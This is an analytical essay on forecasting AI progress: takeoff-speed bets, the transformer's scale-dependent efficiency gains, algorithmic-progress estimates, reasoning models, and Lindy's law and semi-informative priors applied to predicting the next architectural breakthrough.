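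Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on a bet when they discussed Codex, OpenAI's early programming model. Christiano expected its income to start below about $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. He was willing to bet on "literally anything else" against a specific forecast, but they couldn't agree on how to measure a jump. Competition might also keep income low even if the tool became far more useful.

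Christiano eventually gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Since Yudkowsky had given this result about twice the probability, it should shift an undecided observer's odds towards him by a factor of about two. The result is weak evidence about foom, because AI can also reach a milestone early by improving quickly and steadily.

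Christiano was also less certain than the argument suggests. He put the probability of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at about one in three, and the probability of something like Yudkowsky's more extreme picture at 10% to 20%.

### Applying the base rate to AI

Because large jumps are rare, anyone who predicts one needs to argue for it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the common arguments that AI is a special case and finds none convincing, though it treats the question as open. One argument is that a company could copy a finished AI onto millions of computers at once. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread just as easily, but it is only slightly better than the one it replaces, so copying can multiply the effect of a jump without causing one.

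Another argument for a jump is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. It would take the argument more seriously if there were strong evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

AI Impacts also says it would expect more jumps if recent AI progress included a jump of at least ten years on a measure people had already been trying to improve. Christiano's own estimate for Go is right at that threshold. Go had attracted some effort, though not much money, so it arguably qualifies. But it's only one case, and a slightly lower estimate would exclude it.

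The larger problem is that years of past progress are a poor unit for measuring jumps in a field that moves as fast as AI. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump means 17 doublings at once, or about a 140,000-fold increase. An AI that went overnight from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a full working year would be only about six and a half years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts wouldn't count that as even a moderate discontinuity, though it would upset every forecast based on the old trend. Similarly, a secret project with 10,000 times as much compute as any before it would be less than seven years ahead of a trend that grows fourfold a year.

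The historical record supports scepticism about leaps equal to a century of progress, but it provides much less evidence about the smaller leaps that would be enough to transform AI. For those, evidence about the particular technology should count for more. For example, the trend in chemical explosives before 1945 gave no hint of the atomic bomb, but physicists had one several years before anyone built the bomb, from measurements of how much energy a splitting uranium nucleus releases. Nobody has a comparable measurement for a learning algorithm that hasn't been discovered yet.

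## Did the transformer break the trend in language models?

The transformer is the best available test of how a new architecture affects a trend in AI, because researchers measured language models' errors on the same texts before and after it appeared in 2017. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in its running summary of the text.

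### Progress before and after 2017

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months. The researchers fitted a scaling law to the errors of 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. In this law, each passing year has the same effect as adding parameters and data. The 95% range for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months, and the conference version gives a 90% range of 2 to 22 months. Over nine years, the central rate compounds to a saving of about 22,000-fold. The researchers could not observe a saving that large directly because nobody in 2014 trained a model big enough for the comparison.

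To isolate the transformer's effect, "Algorithmic progress in language models" assumes that the architecture lowers a model's avoidable error by a fixed percentage, with a best estimate of 4.6%. An older network would need about 7.2 times as much compute to make up the difference (95% range 3.3 to 45.7). A 7.2-fold gain equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires to call an advance a discontinuity.

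They also checked whether progress sped up by comparing halving times before and after various dates. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the difference was usually small when they split the data at 2016, 2018, 2019 or 2020 instead. A lasting acceleration in 2017 should also show up, somewhat diluted, in the neighbouring splits. The data before 2017 are sparse, so the test could easily miss a moderate change.

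### Looking for the missing gains

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold saving by experiment. They started with ablations, replacing one modern component with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

On a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, most of the savings were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the network's internal values before each main step instead of after it. A newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) gave a 1.67-fold saving, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold. The schedule used to vary the size of the parameter adjustments made less than 5% difference.

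Multiplying the separate savings from four components predicts a combined saving of 3.55-fold, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 1.33-fold when they changed all four together. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts, so this test would give engine improvements too much credit for a century of progress.

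Switching from an LSTM to a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at this scale. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs (in which each token uses only part of the network) brings the total saving to about 76-fold. This leaves a gap of almost 300-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then looked for the rest by varying the scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million on the same collection of web pages. The transformer's advantage grew as the models improved:

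| Point of comparison | Compute an LSTM needs, relative to a transformer |
|---|---|
| Avoidable error of 3.4 | 7.9 times |
| Avoidable error of 2.5 | 29 times |
| Typical compute in 2017 (extrapolated) | About 77 times |
| Typical compute in 2023 (extrapolated) | 352 times |

The last figure is for an early transformer with the training recipe of 2020. That year, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to respond to a tenfold increase in compute by making the model about 5.4 times larger but using only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. The correction hardly matters at 10²⁰ FLOP, but at 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

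Everything else in their reconstruction saves another 2.6-fold, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold. They divide the credit using logarithms because the savings multiply. The transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and adding the Chinchilla correction brings the share to 88%. If their reconstruction is right, the steady eight-month trend came largely from two changes whose value rose as companies spent more on compute.

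### Why the advantage grows

Two scaling laws with different exponents are enough to explain this. Suppose avoidable error falls as A/C^a for the old method and B/C^b for the new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. To match the old method, the new one needs some smaller amount of compute, C′, for which:

B/C′^b = A/C^a

Solving for C′ gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C/C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

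The first factor is a constant. If a and b are equal, the second factor is 1 and the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If b is larger, the saving grows with scale as long as both laws hold.

Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. The gain is therefore proportional to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, and it nearly doubles each time C grows tenfold. An LSTM needs about 98 times as much compute to reduce its avoidable error from 3.4 to 2.5, so the gain should grow by 98^0.28, or 3.6-fold, which agrees with the rise from 7.9 to 29. The 2017 and 2023 transformers had almost the same exponent, so the later refinements helped about equally at every scale.

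If the two curves are extended to smaller amounts of compute, they cross near 10¹³ FLOP, which a modern AI chip can perform in less than a second. Below that, the LSTM would be the better choice. A breakthrough can therefore look minor or even harmful when first tried on a small model, and show a very large benefit only after years of scaling. An eightfold saving in a small test was not enough by itself to predict a later saving of several hundredfold.

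Running several small tests reveals more than running just one. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips of a type introduced in 2017, which was enough to show that the slopes differ. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that what leading companies call a small experiment now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. The Chinchilla correction is a reason for caution about both positions, because the mistaken 2020 recipe was itself extrapolated from models that were too small.

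Researchers have since reported other changes to the exponent. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a content recommendation system whose training exponent is 2.08 times its predecessor's. When an exponent doubles, a/b is one half, so the gain grows with the square root of the old method's compute. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), Chen, Vegesna and colleagues enlarge a language model during training. Their 7.4-billion-parameter model matches a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with about a twentieth of the compute, and the advantage grows with scale. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so some of that twentyfold reduction may come from better data and ordinary refinements. The change in slope is more interesting, and it will matter a great deal if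 it holds at the scale of the largest models.

### How far to trust small models

The largest transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had about one six-thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, and the estimates for 2023 extend the transformer's curve across almost five powers of ten in compute. Small errors in the exponents therefore become large errors in the estimates. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% narrower than measured, the total saving falls from 3,360-fold to 485-fold, and if it is 25% wider, the saving rises to 35,860-fold. The LSTM might also have scaled better with more tuning, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and gave LSTMs much less attention.

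Other choices may have made the transformer look worse than it is. The test passages were only 128 tokens long, and the transformer's ability to look back directly at any earlier word should matter more in longer texts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that Gundlach and colleagues may also underestimate mixture-of-experts. They treat it as a constant twofold saving, but one later study puts the saving at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and another at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, and both found that it grows with scale. If both studies are right, at least three changes, including this one, become more valuable as compute increases.

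Other evidence supports the general pattern better than it supports any exact figure. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. Josephson's team tested three improvements on a 165-million-parameter model, several times larger than any in the newer experiments, and found a combined saving of about 3.5-fold. The team used other published work to estimate the transformer's gain at large scale as 10- to 50-fold.

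Anson Ho, the first author of the eight-month estimate, discussed the criticism in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. He accepted that a handful of changes might account for much of the progress he had measured, but he did not want to rely too heavily on one paper. He worried most that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale, in which case we could learn little about large models from a pattern in tiny ones. He also acknowledged the economist Parker Whitfill's criticism that his original method wrongly assumes every laboratory has equally good algorithms at a given time. With this corrected, the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

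### A bend in the curve or one big idea

People who look at the same history still disagree about whether the transformer broke the trend. One argument that it didn't is that the lowest error achieved by each date shows no obvious step in 2017. At most, the curve gets steeper by less than a factor of two, and part of that change in slope may come from a new way of measuring error. The transformer also had clear forerunners. Its central mechanism, attention, had been improving machine translation since 2014, and the 2017 design removed the recurrent network around it.

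A bend of that size would have made a long forecast wrong, but only gradually. The progress that a 2016 extrapolation predicted over ten years would have taken a little over five at the soonest. By comparison, an invention that produced eight years of progress in one would make the curve eight times steeper.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the opposite emphasis. Byrnes counts the transformer, properly tuned, as one very important idea. He estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 together amount to perhaps a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. This allows up to threefold for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5-fold for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another twofold for tricks they left out. Byrnes says he is far from an expert on the subject, and he wrote the essay quickly, then revised it heavily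 after readers objected.

He explains the eight-month trend with a thought experiment. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2018, and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute, a comparison with LSTMs would show a further tenfold improvement in algorithms by 2025, even though the algorithms had not changed. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with mixture-of-experts models trained on ever more compute. These models' efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but does not improve relative to an ordinary transformer.

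As one reader replied, Ho's data include large and small models from the same years, so in principle the effect of better algorithms can be separated from the effect of more compute. But the newer models in the data also tend to be larger, so the separation is weak.

Byrnes tested his account on nanochat, a small language model that the researcher Andrej Karpathy released. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes divides this 600-fold saving into 6-fold for cheaper hardware, 5-fold for better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold for better use of the hardware, and 8-fold for better data. Because he chose the factors to multiply to 600, the exercise shows only that his account is possible.

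Byrnes's figure of ten is more open to the objection that it leaves things out. Another reader listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimiser, Muon, that might be worth a factor of two by itself. One author replied that the paper covers only 2012 to mid-2023 and that many of these techniques came later. Byrnes had estimated a factor of three to five, and raised it to ten after this exchange. He puts reinforcement learning and reasoning in a separate category, without a number, because they let models do new things instead of doing the same thing with less compute. His factor of ten therefore covers only the learning algorithm that predicts text, and the total for language models must be larger.

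The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because one is measured in compute and the other in error. Error falls so slowly with compute that a large gain in compute efficiency produces only a small drop in error. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer gave a 7.2-fold gain in compute efficiency, but only a 4.6% improvement in error. On a chart of error, a 4.6% step is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between models.

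Whether the transformer passes AI Impacts' ten-year test also depends on how fast everything else was improving. A 77-fold gain is worth about four years of progress at a halving every eight months, or about 17 years at Byrnes's 30% a year. The eight-month rate includes the transformer's own growing advantage, so the proper comparison is with the rate before 2017, for which the data are poor. It is safer to say that the performance trend bent, though there is a stronger case that a single idea was the dominant source of the savings.

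### Catching up with the leaders

Some estimates suggest that progress has recently become much faster than either reading implies. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it estimates how quickly the least compute any model had needed to reach that score fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. MIRI's overall forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold.

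The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold a year, and some were based on only two models. A critic suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. When the analyst removed them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the point. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, because newer models are more likely to be tuned for the benchmarks and more likely to be reasoning models, which use less compute in training but more each time someone runs them.

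Even if the figure is correct, the leading models may not be improving 16-fold a year through better algorithms. A company that is catching up can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance for 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the original model, which DistilBERT needed to learn from.

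Distillation also affects the price of running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year, with about 3-fold a year due to better algorithms. Byrnes attributes most of that 3-fold to distillation. One reader objected that distillation should give a one-time gain, after which small models would improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes answered that this is enough to keep prices falling, because as large models improve, small models trained on their outputs keep reaching scores that used to need a bigger model.

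Much of the disagreement over the speed of progress comes from comparing estimates that measure different things. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up that shares an author with the ablation study, adds an estimate for models of fixed size trained on fixed data.

| Source | What it measures | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm since 2018, after the transformer | 1.3× |
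| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstructed savings at the compute of leading models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Error in predicting text, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's best guess) | All training, including better data and reinforcement learning | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with a score that another model has already reached | 16× to 60× |

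Ho's guess of tenfold a year implies a million-fold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024. He doubts that new algorithms alone could explain this, since the two models have fairly similar designs, and suspects that most of the gain came from better data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes thinks such figures count some gains twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity spent on useful work may fall from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. If its engineers then get back to 60%, they may record a 1.5-fold improvement in efficiency, although the company has only recovered what it lost.

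None of these rates shows that a new architecture has recently changed the trend, because better data and distillation can explain why models catch up quickly without one. The clearest candidate for a second break is a change in how models are trained.

### Reasoning models as a second bend

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini of September 2024, kept the transformer but changed how it was trained. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that on three tests of science and mathematics, early reasoning models gained as much as a conventional model would from about ten times the pre-training compute. Epoch AI's list of its work on *AI software progress* therefore describes them as an improvement as big as the transformer on some benchmarks. That comparison is fair if the transformer was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute,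 but the first reasoning models were a much smaller step if the figure was 77-fold or 352-fold.

Reasoning models' faster rate of improvement matters more than their initial jump in performance. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, judging each by how well it predicted later data. On three measures, the best choice was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

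The fourth measure, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on conditions like these. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of models from before the change, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

A more awkward problem is that the acceleration seems to have started before o1-preview. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration on its index of ability to April 2024, five months before that model. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* finds that METR's time horizons began growing faster even earlier, in February or March 2024, and notes that several models without built-in reasoning already lie on the faster trend. Something other than built-in reasoning may therefore have started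 the acceleration.

The fitting method could explain part of the mismatch. If progress jumps and speeds up at the same time, a fitted line made of two connected segments will bend too early, because it has to start climbing more steeply before the jump to reach the higher line. Based on Epoch AI's published index scores, the line for reasoning models is about five points above the line for other models in September 2024. With slopes of 14 and 6 points a year, the two lines would meet about seven and a half months earlier, in early 2024. This roughly reproduces the puzzling dates, but it doesn't explain why ordinary models were already improving quickly. Around that time, companies were also using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more compute on each answer, and these causes can't be separated by date alone.

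A second bend in 2024 therefore seems likely for mathematics and programming, but nobody has shown one for work in general. It is also unclear whether the reasoning models' advantage grows with scale as the transformer's did. Forethought thinks it probably does, partly because small models level off lower than large ones under reinforcement learning. But nobody has published a comparison like the LSTM one, with matched reasoning and non-reasoning models trained over a wide range of compute.

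## Can the next architectural breakthrough be forecast?

Forecasting a breakthrough could mean predicting what the new idea will be, when someone will find it, or how often comparably important ideas appear. Seismologists can't predict the date of the next large earthquake on a fault, but they can estimate the chance of one within 30 years from how often the fault has slipped before. AI timelines could use the same kind of estimate if breakthroughs come regularly enough to have a rate.

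### What Popper's argument rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the content of future discoveries. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the version in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*: the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. Popper thought the second premise was convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, anyone who had fully described the transformer in 2010 would have invented it then.

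People can know what a discovery must do before they know how to make it. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but he didn't know which element would sustain one. The first reactor ran on 2 December 1942, according to Anderson, a member of the team that built it. Similarly, when Hassabis lists continual learning among AI's weaknesses, he identifies what a new method should do but not how it would work.

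Popper's argument doesn't rule out forecasting the rate of invention. A patent office can estimate how many patents it will grant next year without knowing what the inventions will be. Popper said his argument was compatible with predicting that certain developments would follow under certain conditions.

Karl Popper's warning about trends applies to forecasts of architectural breakthroughs. He distinguished trends, which describe a particular period of history, from scientific laws, which hold everywhere. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes his example of the accumulation of machinery, which would be unlikely to continue if the population shrank rapidly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought long-range unconditional predictions, such as the dates of eclipses, work only for systems that are isolated, unchanging and repetitive.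 AI research is none of these, and its rate of breakthroughs depends on how many people are looking for them, who pays those people and how hard the remaining problems are.

### Inventors who got the date wrong

Yudkowsky made the best-known case against predicting dates in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued, using historical examples of varying quality, that a technology often seems decades away a few years before it arrives, even to the people who will build it.

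Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. Wright admitted this in a 1908 speech, which Today in Science History reproduces in *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*. But other people in the same small field made the opposite mistake. In a letter to the engineer Octave Chanute, Wright noted that three aviation enthusiasts had expected France to surpass the brothers within three months. France still hadn't done so two years later.

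The second example is weaker. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he achieved one. The figure comes from Szilard's recollections, which are also retold in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Fermi first dismissed the idea with "Nuts!", then explained that he meant a remote possibility, about 10%. He was estimating whether a chain reaction was possible, and gave no date. A careful forecaster who gives ten things a 10% chance each should expect one of them to happen. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi later put nuclear power fifty years away, but says he didn't keep the citation.

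Yudkowsky's third example is Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 called the idea of useful energy from atoms "moonshine". Rutherford was talking about bombarding atoms with particles, not about fission as Yudkowsky says, since fission wasn't discovered until the end of 1938. He was right that bombardment used more energy than it produced, but he mistakenly judged the prospects for atomic energy by the only method he knew. The example therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that experts estimate how long a task would take with today's tools.

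Yudkowsky also cites a 2017 survey of 352 machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Others estimated when all occupations could be fully automated, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 121 years. A reader pointed out that the second group had first given dates for several particular jobs, so they may have chosen a later date for "all occupations" to stay consistent. That could explain much of the gap, but a forecast that changes by 77 years depending on the questionnaire is still a poor guide to timing.

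Wright, Fermi and Rutherford were too pessimistic, while Good and Moravec were too optimistic, since their dates for human-level machines have passed. This history therefore supports wide ranges more than early dates. Yudkowsky partly agrees, since he suspects that the best forecasters said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" all along.

One of his readers compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. Nobody can say which roll it will be, but the chance of a 1 within the next ten rolls is 40%. Nobody knows the equivalent odds for an AI breakthrough.

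### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, offers a way to estimate the rate anyway. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he addresses people who think AI is far from matching humans because it needs a new paradigm. He applies Lindy's law to the wait for the next big idea. This rule of thumb says that something that has lasted s years has an even chance of lasting s more.

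The usual derivation treats the present as an ordinary moment in the wait. If the whole wait lasts T years, the fraction already past, s/T, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait ends within the next t years only if T is less than s + t, which means that the fraction past is greater than s/(s + t). The chance of this is:

1 − s/(s + t) = t/(s + t)

Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance of an equally important advance is 3/12, or 25%, within three years, and 10/19, or 53%, within ten. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years and 38% within ten. He concludes that even people who think LLMs are a dead end should give the necessary paradigm a 25% chance of appearing within three to five years, which is about as soon as many believers in LLMs expect human-level AI.

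These figures are much higher than Sempere's 5% to 6% per decade because Sempere estimated the chance of a large jump above the trend, and a new paradigm can arrive without causing one.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander defends Lindy's law as the default when someone knows nothing about a process. He imagines a walker who passes a geyser with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, another within the hour is likely (86% by Lindy's law). If it was 100,000 years ago, the chance is almost zero.

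*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) showed that the formula is not a universal rule. Learning how long a wait has lasted only rules out shorter total waits. The chances of longer ones depend on what the forecaster already believed, and the formula follows from one particular set of beliefs. It gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. It also fails for a radioactive atom with a known decay rate, because the atom's chance of decaying in the next year is the same however long it has lasted.

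The forecast also depends on whether "lasting s more" refers to the median or the mean remaining wait. Alexander uses the median, while *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which concerns how long signs of alien technology might last, uses the mean. If the mean remaining wait equals the time already past, the chance of no breakthrough within t years is (s/(s + t))². For the transformer, this raises the chance of a breakthrough within three years from 25% to 44%, and within ten years from 53% to 78%. In Alexander's version, there is a 10% chance that the wait will last more than another 81 years, and the mean wait is infinite.

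### Starting from a first guess

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) offers a more careful method for forecasting under the same kind of ignorance. Davidson forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself, not just the next big idea. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that it had not yet succeeded.

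Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains the basic model, in which each calendar year is one attempt with the same unknown chance of success. The simplest way to estimate that chance is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. After 64 years without success, this is 1 in 66, and the chance of at least one success in the 16 years to 2036 is about 20%.

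Lindy's law gives 16/80, or 20%, for the same wait. The two formulas are nearly the same, so Davidson's main criticism of Laplace's rule also applies to Alexander. Laplace's rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance, which is far too high for a goal as hard as human-level AI. Similarly, someone using Lindy's law in 2018, a year after the transformer, would have predicted a 50% chance of an equally important idea by 2019.

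Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-year chance he chose by judgement, usually between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He based it on what first-year chance would have been sensible for other ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields had tried to build. In his preferred version, if the first-year chance is 1 in X, the chance of success in the next year after n years without success is 1 in (X + n). The chance of success by 2036 is 20% with a first-year chance of 50%, and 4% with a first-year chance of 1 in 300.

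Counting research effort instead of years raised Davidson's estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 to 8%, and counting growth in compute raised it to 15%, because both were growing fast. He combined the estimates based on years, research effort and compute, with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible, and got 8%. Other assumptions he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out how capable AI already was, so the estimate was only a starting point even in 2021, and the progress since then should change it substantially.

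The same correction applies to Alexander's question. Suppose the chance of another transformer-sized idea was one in ten in the first year after the transformer. After nine years without one, the chance is 14% within the next three years and 36% within the next ten, compared with Alexander's 25% and 53%.

A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the same explanation on LessWrong, objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning and called the approach useless. The first-year figure is subjective, as Davidson admits. But Lindy's law doesn't avoid this problem, because it also implies a first-year figure, even though nobody chose it.

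### Which breakthroughs count

Alexander's list of landmarks runs from neural networks in the 1950s to reasoning models in 2024. He thinks of it as a family tree and asks how far back human-level AI would branch off from LLMs. For LeCun, the branch would come after deep learning but before LLMs. The answer decides which year the clock starts, and so almost everything about the forecast:

| Last advance of the required size | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
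|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network (1967) | 5% | 14% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16% | 38% |
| Transformer (2017) | 25% | 53% |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings (2022) | 43% | 71% |
| Reasoning models (2024) | 60% | 83% |

The estimates depend more on which advances count as major breakthroughs than on small differences in their dates. Dating deep learning from AlexNet in 2012 raises its ten-year chance only from 38% to 42%. Epoch AI rates the first reasoning models as highly as the transformer on some benchmarks. If they are as important, counting from 2024 instead of from the transformer's introduction raises the ten-year chance from 53% to 83%.

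The list also relies on hindsight, because the transformer's full advantage appeared only as developers scaled it up. Its successor could already be in a paper that few people have read.

### More researchers and harder problems

Alexander expects the wait to be shorter than Lindy's law suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown at what he calls an unprecedented pace, and AI will soon add to their work. He gives no figures, but if the number of researchers doubles every five years, the next nine years would produce about 3.5 times as much research as the last nine. Applying Lindy's law to research effort instead of calendar time would then cut the median wait from nine years to about four.

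A reader of *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* reached a similar result by considering how many people are interested in the question over time. If their number grows exponentially, most of them live near the end of the wait, and a typical one lives about one doubling time before it ends.

On the other hand, the easiest ideas may already have been found. If the next breakthrough needs about 3.5 times as much work as the last nine years produced, the median wait is back to nine years. Alexander thinks the work needed for a breakthrough usually rises with the work being done in a growing field, so big advances come at roughly constant intervals. His own list doesn't fit this pattern, since 43 years separate the multi-layer perceptron from deep learning, and only seven separate deep learning from the transformer.

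The number of researchers is also a poor measure of how many are looking for a new paradigm. If most new researchers work on improving LLMs, the total could double while the number looking for alternatives hardly grows.

### From an idea to a working system

A new paradigm as revolutionary as the transformer might not supply what LLMs lack. If breakthroughs arrive at random, at an average of one every nine years, the chance of at least one within a decade is 67%. If only half of them would solve the problem, the chance of at least one that does is 43%. If any breakthrough would count but AI needs two, the upper end of Hassabis's "one or two", the chance is about 30%.

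Turning an idea into a product also takes time. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander argues that developers spent most of this time scaling up, and that a company with today's data centres could skip that stage. If he is wrong and the next paradigm also needs five years, the idea must arrive within five years to produce a useful system within ten. Under Lindy's law, the chance of that is 36% for a transformer-sized advance and 24% for one the size of deep learning. With a two-year delay, the chances rise to 47% and 33%.

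Alexander's 25% is much less solid than the arithmetic makes it look, because reasonable changes to his assumptions can move the ten-year figure below 20% or above 80%. His calculation is still useful against the common mistake of concluding that AI is many decades away just because it needs a breakthrough. That conclusion also requires evidence that breakthroughs are slow to come.

### Would a new paradigm continue the old trend?

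Alexander's second argument, which uses no dates, is that new paradigms have allowed scaling to continue once an old method could no longer turn compute into results efficiently. He thinks LLMs still do this efficiently, so the leading companies have no reason to risk replacing them. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try alternatives that they "already have lying around". Progress would then resume where LLMs stopped, at the same rate. If so, the LLM trend would give roughly the right dates for human-level AI even if LLMs never reached that level themselves.

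Reasoning models are the best recent evidence for this, since they kept progress going while other models improved slowly. But they are still LLMs, and the rate of progress more than doubled instead of staying the same.

Alexander's example of the airspeed record shows how such a sequence can end. Propellers gave way to turbojets and then to ramjets, each taking over as the last approached its limit. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. Extrapolating the trend would have worked through several changes of engine before failing for decades.

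The weakest part of the argument is the claim that spare paradigms are available, for which Alexander gives no evidence. It also fits badly with his first argument. Suppose that LLMs stall in 2028, 11 years after the transformer, and nobody has a successor. Under Lindy's law, the chance of finding one in the next six months is only 4%. A delay of a few months is plausible only if a replacement already exists and researchers just have to recognise and scale it.

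The argument also depends on companies holding back the alternatives until LLMs stall. Some researchers, including LeCun, Silver and Shazeer, are already pursuing them. If one of these researchers succeeds before then, the new method will add to the progress from LLMs, and AI will advance faster than the trend.

A new method also has to suit the data centres that companies have already built. The chips in them are best at doing many similar calculations in parallel. The transformer suits these chips because, unlike an LSTM, it can process every position in a training text at once. A system that learned chemistry by running its own experiments would spend much of its time waiting for results, however many chips it had.

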